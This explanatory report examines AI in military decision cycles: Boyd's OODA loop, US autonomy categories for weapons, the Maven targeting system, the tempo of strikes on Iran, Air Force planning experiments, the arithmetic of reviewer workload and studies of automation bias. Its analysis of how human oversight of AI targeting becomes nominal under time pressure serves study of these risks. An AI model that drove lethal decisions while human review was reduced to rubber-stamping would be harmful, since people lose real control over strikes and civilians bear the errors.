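# AI in the OODA Loop: Decision Speed, Delegated Command and Human Oversight When Communications Fail

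## Boyd's decision cycle and the forms of human control

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of how people and organisations make decisions in a conflict. John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot and colonel in the US Air Force, developed it. Each side repeats the cycle, and its actions change what the other side has to observe next. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to complete the cycle faster. How much human control this allows depends on how the cycle works and on what "control" means for a particular weapon.

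### From air combat to a general theory

Boyd flew F-86 fighters at the end of the Korean War and then spent six years teaching and studying air tactics at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School. After he retired in 1975, he read military history backwards, from the Second World War to Sun Tzu, and put what he found into a slide briefing called "Patterns of Conflict". Air University Press later published it with his other briefings as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

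The briefing starts with the fighter Boyd wanted, one that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent while out-turning it. Such an aircraft could switch abruptly from one manoeuvre to another, which he called a fast transient, leaving its opponent to respond to a move that was already over. His examples included the F-86 against the Soviet-built MiG-15 in Korea and, on the scale of armies, the German defeat of France in 1940. In both, he thought, the winner got inside the loser's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, so that the loser's understanding no longer matched events and his force fell into confusion. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, Raska (2025) traces the idea into the US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 and the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* of 1989.

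A simple example shows the four steps. Suppose a crew runs a missile battery that guards an air base. An aircraft the crew cannot identify appears on the radar 50 kilometres away, flying towards the base at 900 kilometres an hour. It will arrive in 200 seconds.

The crew observes the aircraft's height, speed and course, and sends an electronic request for identification, which gets no answer. It then orients by working out what those facts mean. The aircraft could be an attacker, an airliner that has strayed from its route, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Flight schedules, the enemy's habits and the previous week's events all affect which of these seems likely. The crew decides to call the pilot on an emergency frequency before doing anything else, and it acts by making the call. If the aircraft turns away, that is a new observation, and the cycle starts again with perhaps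 150 seconds left.

### Why the full diagram is more than a circle

Richards (2020) argues in *Boyd's OODA Loop* that Boyd never drew the loop as four boxes in a ring and never claimed that going through any loop more quickly gave a decisive advantage, though popular accounts do both. Boyd's slides only partly support the second point. Early in "Patterns of Conflict" he wrote that to win "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries", before adding that getting inside their loop was better yet. But later in the same briefing he described operating inside an opponent's loop as acting less conspicuously and more irregularly, as well as more quickly.

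Boyd used the term for about twenty years before he drew the loop. In early 1995 he mailed a pencil draft to Chet Richards, who wrote the 2020 article, and asked him to turn it into a computer graphic. Richards recalls in Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) that they argued mostly about which arrows inside the orientation box should be solid or dashed and which way they should point. The finished drawing appeared that year in Boyd's last briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*.

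Orientation takes up most of Boyd's diagram. In that box he put cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the analysis and synthesis by which a person takes old ideas apart and builds new ones from the pieces. He labelled the decision box "hypothesis" and the action box "test". These labels fit the air-defence crew well, since its radio call tests the hypothesis that the aircraft is a lost airliner, and the pilot's response or silence is the result.

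In Boyd's diagram, two arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" leave the orientation box. One runs back to observation, because what people already believe governs where they look. A crew that suffered a low-level raid last week will keep its sensors pointed low and will be quick to read a descending track as an attack. A crew stationed beside a civil air route will look for a transponder code first. Even with identical radars, the two crews may collect different evidence about the same aircraft.

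The other arrow runs from orientation to action, bypassing the decision box. If the unidentified aircraft releases a missile that homes on radar signals, a practised operator switches the radar off before anyone has discussed it. Richards thinks that most action against an opponent should flow from orientation in this way, without written orders or spoken commands. He cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who concluded that working through a series of stages before acting is too slow and too easy to disrupt. Richards still sees a use for the circular process. In Slightly East of New's *Boyd’s Really Real OODA Loop* (2012), he says that it describes how people build and revise their mental models, while the direct link describes how they should use those models against a thinking opponent.

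Boyd's direct link from orientation to action is a problem for anyone who wants a person to approve each use of force, because that rule requires every such action to pass through the decision step. Boyd could let people skip the step because training and experience had already built the judgment into their orientation. Software that fires as soon as it recognises a target also skips it, but relies on the rules its designers wrote and the data they trained it on instead of experience. The software is therefore comparable to a practised pilot only to the extent that it performs well in situations nobody prepared it for.

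### Loops inside loops

Jim Storr, a British officer whom Richards quotes, pointed out that a division takes about 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one, so its OODA loop should last 36 hours or more. Yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr concluded that forces observe, orient and act continuously but decide only occasionally, and that "there is no OODA loop". Richards replies that this refutes the simple circular version of the loop but not Boyd's own diagram.

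Another reply, from Boyd's own slides, is that a division has several loops. Each level from the platoon to the theatre has its own cycle, and the cycles are longer at higher levels because a higher headquarters has more events to consider and more detail to control. A battalion can respond to an ambush in minutes while the division works on the next day's plan at a slower pace, and Storr's 36 hours describe only that slower, outer loop.

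The air-defence case has at least four of these cycles. The guidance system in an interceptor missile corrects its course many times a second. The crew's cycle lasts a minute or two. A regional headquarters that moves batteries and opens or closes air corridors works in hours, and the theatre command above it in days. Decisions made in the longer cycles limit those made in the shorter ones. Headquarters tells the crew which corridors are open to airliners and whether it may fire on an aircraft just because it has failed to identify itself. The crew then chooses which aircraft the missile pursues.

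Boyd worried about how the fast lower levels could keep their speed without the force losing cohesion. Drawing on German practice, he proposed giving junior commanders wide freedom within a common purpose, an approach now known as mission command. Because the cycles are nested, a short one can also keep running on old instructions. If headquarters opens a corridor to airliners and the message does not get through, the crew will keep using an outdated map, and each of its quick decisions will repeat the same mistake.

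### Who selects the target

Discussions of military AI usually describe human control by a person's position relative to the loop. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, but it matches the three phrases to three US policy categories from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

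Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised systems are a subset of autonomous ones, so US policy classes a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous even though its operators can intervene.

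A weapon is semi-autonomous if a human operator selects its targets, even if much of the other work is automated. The air-defence battery may find the aircraft, track it, label it as probably hostile, put it at the top of a list and calculate the best moment to fire. It is still semi-autonomous if it fires only after the operator chooses the aircraft as a target, even if the missile then steers itself all the way. "Fire and forget" missiles belong in this class.

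Suppose the crew now switches the same battery to an automatic mode in which it fires at any track that meets set criteria, such as a high speed, a course towards the base and no reply to the identification request. The crew watches the screen and can abort. This is the supervised case, in which an operator who does nothing has in effect allowed the shot. Militaries want this mode for attacks too fast or too numerous for anyone to approve each interception, and the directive has separate provisions for local defence of that kind. If the crew activates the battery and then leaves, with no means of interrupting it, the human is out of the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an early example of such a weapon, the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s.

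So one battery can fall into each category, depending on which mode it is switched to and who is present. The same holds for weapons already in the field. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission alone, as having an operator "on the loop". Its chief executive said in 2023, however, that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on its users' choice as well as on its engineering. That is right, but operating procedure is much easier to change than hardware, and a force that keeps a human in the loop of a weapon that can operate alone can later stop doing so without building anything.

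The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is also unclear because an operator's selection can go out of date. The directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class of targets or a type, such as a particular model of tank. It gives no rule for how long a selection remains valid once the group has broken up. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation which reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person chose those tanks while they were in formation, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one.

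### Advice and action

All of these categories apply to weapons, but much military AI is decision-support software, which gathers information, ranks options or recommends a course of action while a person formally decides. Suppose the air-defence crew's launcher has no automatic mode, and a separate program at headquarters scores every aircraft in the region and sends the crew a list of likely attackers. The program cannot fire anything, and Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover a program like this one.

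The distinction between advice and action works well for deciding who fired a weapon, but it is a poor guide to how much a system influenced the decision. Decision support enters Boyd's cycle at observation and orientation, and Boyd held that orientation shapes everything after it. If a crew learns of an aircraft only as the top entry on a list of attackers, the system has already done much of the crew's orienting. The crew may then approve the shot without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias. Newer products blur the line further. Just Security points to what Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step tasks alongside human staff, and finds it unclear where these systems would fall in the Pentagon's scheme.

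### Too little time, or no connection

A person can hold formal authority over a weapon and still have no real control over what it does. This can happen when they are connected to the weapon but have too little time to decide. A missile flying at three times the speed of the unidentified aircraft would cover the 50 kilometres in 67 seconds, and a crew facing ten of them at once could give each less than seven seconds. The volume of decisions can also leave too little time, even with no missile in the air. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes the use in Gaza of Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets. A human in the loop authorised each resulting strike, often after spending about twenty seconds on the target.

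Human control can also fail for lack of a connection. An officer may have an hour to reconsider an attack but no way to reach the drone, because the enemy is jamming the radio or the drone has flown out of range. Militaries value autonomy partly because it lets drones keep operating when the connection is lost. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, but each drone could adjust its flight path after losing the pilot's signal, as Just Security recounts.

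The officer with a dead radio and the operator with twenty seconds to decide need different remedies, a better radio for one and more review time for the other. A broken link also changes what kind of weapon the operator has. A remote battery that needs approval for every shot can no longer fire, even at a real attacker. In supervised automatic mode, the battery can still fire at an attacker or a lost airliner, and the crew cannot stop it because their only control was an abort signal sent over the link.

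## How AI shortens each step of the cycle

Software can speed up all four steps of Boyd's loop, but each step relies mainly on a different kind of software, and each kind fails differently. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find targets and plan strikes, now covers the whole loop, and officials have demonstrated it publicly.

### Maven's origins

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that grew out of the project. As CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains, a user can pick a target on its map, choose a weapon and order the strike without switching to another program. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and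 International Studies, a research institute in Washington.)

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) traces Maven's spread from a disappointing first test by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in August 2020 to early 2026, when every US combatant command had licences for it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

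Maven gained a large language model after November 2024, when Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. The arrangement broke down in 2026. Anthropic refused to drop terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in May the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors it allows on its most secret networks from one to eight.

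### Observe: finding objects in the data

Suppose an enemy drives a truck-mounted missile launcher into a wood, and a satellite photographs it. The photograph joins a stream of drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version of Maven in 2024, according to reporting that CSIS cites. Computer-vision models, neural networks trained on labelled pictures, search the imagery for the kinds of object they have learned to recognise. They mark the launcher with a yellow box on an analyst's screen, along with a label, a place and a time.

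Most of the time AI saves at this step was previously spent searching and copying. Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. Stanley said commanders once waited hours for new satellite images and now see them within minutes, with possible targets already marked.

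A vision model becomes unreliable when the scene differs from its training pictures. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a model trained on European or winter landscapes that has to find tanks in a desert. They add that such a model can attach a wrong label with high confidence, so its confidence score is a poor guide to which labels need checking. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps saw their algorithm get worse as the weather changed, and the developers then improved it. A launcher that the model misses is harder to notice, because no yellow box appears for anyone to question.

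### Orient: building a common picture

At the next step, the software combines the detection with intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces and civilians to produce a common operating picture, a map that is the same at every headquarters. Much of this work is data integration, or matching records in different formats that refer to the same object, and it needs little AI. The language model then analyzes the combined data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. In the launcher's case, the model might identify the truck as part of a battery that has moved every night this week and is probably about to fire.

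That assessment is an inference, and a language model can write an equally fluent one when the reports do not support it. The common picture can also be wrong without any fault in the AI. If an old record lists a building as military, every headquarters sees it marked that way, and nobody has a separate record to compare it with. (A preliminary CENTCOM assessment, which Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes, blamed outdated maps for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.)

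Faster reading can also let staff use information they would otherwise leave out. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that scans free-text sources for signs of civilians near a target. Analysts working by hand can rarely use these sources because there are too many to read in a fast targeting cycle. Whether AI improves orientation therefore depends partly on what a force asks it to look for. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) expects orientation to become "increasingly machine-mediated" as decision times shrink, which would make the choice of what to look for more important.

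### Decide: ranking targets and drafting plans

The inputs are now the assessed targets and the commander's priorities. Klare reports that commanders using Maven with Claude could list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Software can also draft courses of action, which are outline plans that state who does what, with which weapons and in what order. The options for the launcher might be to fire rockets at it now, send an aircraft in an hour, or keep watching to see where the crew reloads.

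Language models can draft and explain such plans, while more conventional algorithms search through combinations of aircraft, weapons and routes. A ranking of plans depends on weights that somebody chose, and a commander who does not know them may mistake a designer's preference for a military judgment. A plan that is correct about the target, the aircraft and the fuel can still fail if it leaves out the weather and assigns a sensor that cannot see through the day's cloud.

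### Act: assigning a weapon and sending the order

Once a person has approved the strike, someone still has to choose a unit and give it orders. Maven's recommendation algorithm compares the available aircraft and artillery by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. After human approval, the system sends the target and the fire order directly to the Army's artillery control software, so nobody has to retype coordinates. This step is mostly optimisation and message handling, and it typically fails because of bad data about a force's own units. For example, the algorithm may pick the nearest rocket battery if its data doesn't show that the battery fired its last rockets an hour ago.

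Software does not make the weapon arrive sooner. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that American B-2 bombers flew a 37-hour round trip to strike Iran (Department of War, also called the Department of Defense, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). After a strike, new imagery and damage reports go back to the observation step. Klare writes that Maven can review those reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

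### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people, using Maven, could match the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history.

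The comparison shows a hundredfold saving in staff for similar output, not a hundredfold gain in speed. It also compares exercises with a war. The corps developed its method in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise, but nobody ran the same problem with and without the software. The result is good evidence that Maven removes a great deal of clerical work, but weaker evidence about performance against an enemy who hides, deceives and jams.

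### The tempo of Operation Epic Fury

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CENTCOM figures in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). Israel National News reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, gave a total of nearly 2,000 before the hundredth hour. The later totals below come from successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The daily averages are these rounded totals divided by the number of days.

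| Time since the start | Targets struck, total | Average per day since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | more than 1,000 | about 1,000 | Defense One |
| Just under 100 hours | nearly 2,000 | about 300 | Israel National News |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | about 450 | CENTCOM |
| 29 days | more than 11,000 | about 310 | CENTCOM |
| 38 days | more than 13,000 | about 220 | CENTCOM |

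The first day was more than twice as busy as the average day in any later period. Preparation probably explains much of that. Caine said the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets, and that the strikes had hit "hundreds of pre-planned targets". An air force with a finished list can strike very fast even if it drew up the list slowly. The number of aircraft and missiles in place also limits the count, so the first-day figure doesn't measure how quickly Maven found targets. The later pace of several hundred a day is a better guide to sustained targeting, though it also mixes old targets with new ones.

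CENTCOM has said much less about AI than the press has. In a video on 11 March, Cooper said that AI could finish in seconds some work that had once taken hours or even days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that he did not name any system. Stanley, who works at the Pentagon and not at CENTCOM, went further, saying that the operation had "leveraged" Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. The claim that Claude and Maven together generated and ranked roughly 1,000 targets for the first day comes from a Washington Post report, which Kane and Chaudhry repeat. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment when the news agency AFP asked how Maven had performed, according to Pigman's *AI at war* (2026).

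The Pentagon reported that the military's daily use of Maven peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. This shows heavy use, but the Pentagon gave Breaking Defense no specific examples of what the system had produced in the war.

Published estimates of the speed-up do not agree either. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion, which US forces fought without Maven. If they are right, the number of targets struck per day cannot have risen tenfold. The tenfold figure may come from a different measure, such as targeting speed. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain.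 The book also gives a figure of 5,000 targets in one day, far above anything in CENTCOM's totals.

### Machine-written plans against human ones

The US Air Force has compared human and machine planning more directly, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). After the first experiment, in the summer of 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people.

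DASH 2 tested tools for choosing a weapon to use against an already identified target. Six company teams and one Air Force team each had two weeks to build a tool, and the organisers then compared crews working with and without the tools. In the service's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with accuracy "on par" with theirs. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

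A major general on the project described the results more cautiously. He said that human staff took about 16 minutes to write three courses of action and the AI tools took about eight seconds to write ten, but that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as a failure to match the sensor to the weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference in speed from his figures, which is the gain per plan. A commander waiting for the full set would get it 120 times sooner. The general's warning and the claim of equal accuracy can both be true, because the human plans also contained errors.

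DASH 3, held in September 2025, moved from single weapon choices to whole courses of action and included British and Canadian operators. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

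The human score looks low partly because the organisers chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled and drifting warship, for people who mostly knew air operations. The participants also had about 20 pages to read beforehand, worked under deliberate time pressure and used unclassified substitutes for their normal systems. The best tool had help from its developers, who cleaned the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance before the test. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explained all this in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). He added that none of the tools was ready for operations and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

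The 97 percent figure is for the best tool, while the 48 percent describes typical human work, so the gap between an average tool and an average crew could be much smaller. The organisers also simulated weather by hand, announcing closed airfields and delays, so DASH 3 did little to test whether the tools had overcome the weather errors of DASH 2. The experiments do show that software can write usable plans very quickly from well-prepared data, but not how it would perform with the incomplete and contradictory data of a real headquarters. The series continued in July 2026 with tools that recommend actions against targets as well as drafting plans, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026).

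### The 72-hour air plan

Most large air operations follow a much slower cycle than any of these experiments. US doctrine allows 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the day on which aircraft carry it out. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied where AI could help in this cycle. Nobody has built the system they propose.

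| Stage | Hours before execution | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Outside the study |
| Choosing and ranking targets | 60–36 | Replace separate spreadsheets and slides with one current list |
| Matching weapons and aircraft to targets | 48–18 | Gather data on weapons and crews; schedule aircraft, tankers and escorts |
| Writing and sending the orders | 18–12 | Generate the detailed orders and versions for allies |

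The scheduling problem resembles the one parcel companies solve every day, with weapons as the parcels and aircraft as the vans. By one estimate, software could produce a schedule in minutes, and the whole task, including human review and revision, might take a few hours instead of the present 12 to 18. Under this proposal, experienced people would still plan each attack in detail.

Faster scheduling would also make the plan easier to change. The target list closes 36 hours before execution, and one late addition can force changes to aircraft, escorts and refuelling throughout the plan. A separate process handles urgent targets, but only a few aircraft stand by for it. According to a first-hand account, General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq, was repeatedly frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit targets already on file.

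The main obstacle they found is access to data. Much of the necessary information concerns the military's own forces and sits in spreadsheets and slides kept by individual squadrons. In one of their examples, a target needs four long-range missiles, and the software finds two suitable F-35s and two available pilots. If it lacks the pilots' current qualifications, someone must call the squadron to ask whether the pilots may fire that missile. Better algorithms would not remove that delay. Units guard such records, sometimes for the sensible reason that outsiders might misread them. The data problem also limits what can be learned from DASH 3, because the winning team had dealt with its data before timing began.

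### The arithmetic of the bottleneck

A simple formula shows how much a faster machine can achieve. Let *M* be the time taken by work that AI can speed up, *h* the time people spend deliberating, and *k* the factor by which AI speeds up *M*. If the two follow one another, the cycle takes

*M*/*k* + *h*.

Suppose a staff spends 50 minutes gathering data and preparing options, and its commander then deliberates for 10 minutes, so the cycle takes 60 minutes without AI. If AI makes the staff's work 100 times faster, the cycle takes 50/100 + 10 = 10.5 minutes, which is 5.7 times faster. The 10 minutes of deliberation remain however fast the AI is, so speeding up the staff's work alone can't make the cycle more than six times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

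Deliberation took a sixth of the original cycle but takes 95 percent of the new one. A faster machine can now save at most 30 seconds, while halving the commander's deliberation time, *h*, would save five minutes. Anyone under orders to speed up the cycle further will therefore try to reduce *h*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this pressure among the risks of decision-support software. They warn that because AI does not speed up every step equally, leaders may underestimate how much time and how many people a difficult judgment still needs.

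The same limit applies to the air plan. Under the proposal, software would speed up three stages that run from 60 to 12 hours before execution, 48 hours in all. Even if it did all of that work instantly, the 12 hours of guidance at the start and the 12 hours between the orders and the first flights would remain. The cycle would shrink from 72 hours to 24, a threefold gain at most. The real gain would be smaller because these stages also include human judgments that the proposal would keep.

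AI can also make *h* longer, because more plans take longer to check. In DASH 2, people took 16 minutes to write three plans, and the software took 8 seconds to write ten. If a commander needs one minute to check each plan, whoever wrote it, the total is 19 minutes for the human plans and just over 10 for the software's. The software is 120 times faster at writing but less than twice as fast overall. The commander can save time by checking only three of the ten plans, but then has to trust the software to have ranked the right three at the top.

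Probasco reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people divided that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, without breaks or second opinions.

A force can also use the time it saves for more review. In the first example, a commander who doubled deliberation to 20 minutes would still complete the cycle in 20.5 minutes, almost three times as fast as before. An opponent with the same software who deliberated for only 10 minutes would finish in about half that time.

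## What human review can do at machine speed

Once AI has sped up the rest of the cycle, human approval of the target takes up most of the remaining time. The reviewer can always save time by approving faster, but whether the approval still involves any judgment depends on what the reviewer knows and can do beforehand.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software recommends an air strike on a warehouse that it labels, with 92 percent confidence, as a store for drone parts. The reviewer needs to see the evidence behind that score, because the same score could come from ten lorries that drove there from a known drone factory or from one ambiguous phone call.

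An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that during a fast operation, nobody can read all the intercepts, images and movement records that the software has processed. A reviewer can catch some errors by noticing that a target looks odd, but cannot confirm that the system reasoned correctly. Having the reviewer repeat all of the machine's work would remove most of the reason for using it.

This dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. The software may have searched a million images to pick out the warehouse, but the reviewer may need only the latest photograph of the building. If it shows market stalls in the yard, the reviewer should stop the strike.

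For that check to work, the reviewer must know how old each piece of evidence is and where it came from. Software that merges many sources can hide both. Three databases that list the warehouse as military look like three confirmations, even if two of them copied the entry from the third ten years ago. Faster operations leave staff less time to update old records and reviewers less time to trace them.

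The reviewer also needs options besides approving the strike and rejecting the target for good. With only those two, a reviewer who is unsure may approve the strike for fear of letting a real drone store survive. The reviewer should also be able to ask for another look, a smaller bomb or a strike at night when the street is empty. These options start to disappear once the aircraft are on their way.

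Some objections also have nothing to do with whether the target is correct. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser answers a separate question, "should we?" A lawful strike can still divide a coalition or anger a country whose support is needed for a peace settlement. No fixed rule settles whether a lawful strike should go ahead, so the policy adviser needs time to think and often to consult someone else.

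Finally, reviewers must have enough time and be free to refuse. Officers whose superiors count approved targets will soon learn that refusals are unwelcome. Reviewers must also understand what they are approving. The Cipher Brief describes a Microsoft programme, not involving AI, in which engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems and "digital escorts" in the United States entered their changes. The escorts often approved changes they did not understand, and this kind of approval causes delay without improving safety.

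### How much work a team can review

A short calculation shows when time runs out. Let *r* be the number of targets that arrive per hour, *s* the hours a reviewer spends on each, and *c* the number of reviewers on duty. Each hour, the new targets bring *rs* hours of work, and the team can do *c* hours of it. The load on the team is therefore

*rs*/*c*.

If the load is above 1, a backlog grows for as long as targets keep arriving at that rate.

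US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of Operation Epic Fury, or about 41.7 an hour. If 10 reviewers had been on duty throughout and had reviewed every target that day, spending 14.4 minutes on each would have kept them fully occupied, with no time for breaks. The real staffing is not public, and officers may have approved many of the targets weeks earlier.

If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the team finishes 30 targets an hour while nearly 42 arrive, a load of 1.39. At the end of the day, 280 of the 1,000 targets are still waiting. If two people must check every target independently, each can spend only 7.2 minutes on it for the team to keep up.

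A load slightly below 1 also causes trouble, because targets do not arrive evenly. In the standard queueing model of a single reviewer, with random arrivals and review times, the average wait before a review begins is

*s* × load/(1 − load).

If reviews average 10 minutes, the wait is 10 minutes at a load of 0.5 but 90 minutes at a load of 0.9. A mobile missile launcher could be gone by then, so commanders have a reason to hurry reviewers even when the team can in principle keep up.

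A headquarters with a growing backlog can add reviewers, send them fewer targets or shorten each review. Shortening reviews is the easiest because it needs no extra staff and leaves the number of strikes unchanged. Reviewers in Gaza reportedly often spent 20 seconds on each target from the Lavender system. At that rate, one person could get through 1,000 targets in under six hours. The formula would then show no staffing problem, so a force that reports only that a human reviewed every target has given little evidence that the reviews were meaningful.

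Reviewers can spend more time on some targets than on others. If 800 of the 1,000 are tanks in open desert that take five minutes each, the 10 reviewers have 52 minutes for each of the other 200. But sorting targets this way is risky if old records make a difficult target look easy. Software can also shorten a review without weakening it, by opening the newest image automatically or marking sources that disagree.

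Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Its proposal lets commanders waive the rule and exempts time-critical defensive systems. Five seconds may be enough to stop an attack on a target that is plainly wrong on the screen, but it is far too short to find out how old a record is. The rule would therefore do little for people reviewing target lists.

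### Experiments on trust in machines

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept the machine's answer too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

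The pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make officers more prone to automation bias if it gives them confidence without much understanding. However, Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' existing knowledge of AI rather than assigning them to training, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

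*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments that simulated drone strikes, with 558 participants in total. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall the label of one image and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. The task was designed to leave participants unsure, which is when advice has the most influence, so the results are less informative about cases where a reviewer can look at the evidence again.

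Professionals make similar mistakes with language models. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the doctors who received correct advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The trial was small and medical, but it is more relevant to a modern headquarters than many older experiments because it studied trained people using a fluent language model.

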